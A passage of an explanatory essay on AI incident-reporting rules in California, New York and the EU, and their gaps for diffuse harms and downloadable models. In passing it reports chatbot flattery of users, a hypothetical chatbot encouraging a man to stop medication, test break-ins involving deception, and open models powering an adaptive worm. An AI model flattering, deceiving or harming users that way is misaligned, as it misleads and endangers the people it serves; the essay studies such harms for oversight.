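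Fear of punishment can also discourage honest reports. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems work well both for learning from incidents and for punishing those responsible, because people report less when they expect a fine. American aviation separates the two functions. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, but the space agency NASA runs the voluntary reporting system, keeps reporters anonymous and can't penalise them. California's reports go to an emergency agency, while New York's will go to a department that can enforce the law. If Wei and Heim are right, companies may report more openly to California's agency than to New York's.

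The narrow definitions are the biggest weakness of the state laws. They probably would not have required a report on any of the main incidents in released products described so far. GPT-4o's flattery involved no stolen weights or loss of control. The mental health crises that Hill and Valentino-DeVries found among ChatGPT users were separate cases over several months. The Tumbler Ridge killings do not seem to fit any of the four reportable events. Even the break-ins during tests, which caused no deaths or injuries, would count only if they met the condition about deception.

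The EU's definition is wider. A single death or serious harm to one person's health can be enough, even if the AI system caused it indirectly. But the developer first has to recognise a connection. If a man stops taking his medication after weeks of encouragement from a chatbot, his family may blame the illness and his doctor may never see the chats. Regulators also wouldn't hear about the effect that Cheng and colleagues measured, in which flattering advice made people somewhat less willing to apologise. It may affect millions of users, but no single conversation would count as a serious incident.

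Laws limited to frontier developers also leave out smaller models that people can download. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used publicly available models to power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang argue for incident reporting that is independent of developers. Such reporting is nearly essential for downloaded models, because the developer has no logs to search and may not know who is using its model. The victims, or the companies that host their computers, would have to send the reports.

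To cover slow and diffuse harm, it would be better to require companies to report regular totals, such as the number of complaints about self-harm and the number of conversations in the same period, than to widen the definition of a critical safety incident. A wider definition would bring back over-reporting. The Australian regulator eSafety has shown that companies can supply counts of confirmed complaints. With usage figures as well, it could have compared the services' complaint rates, at least roughly.
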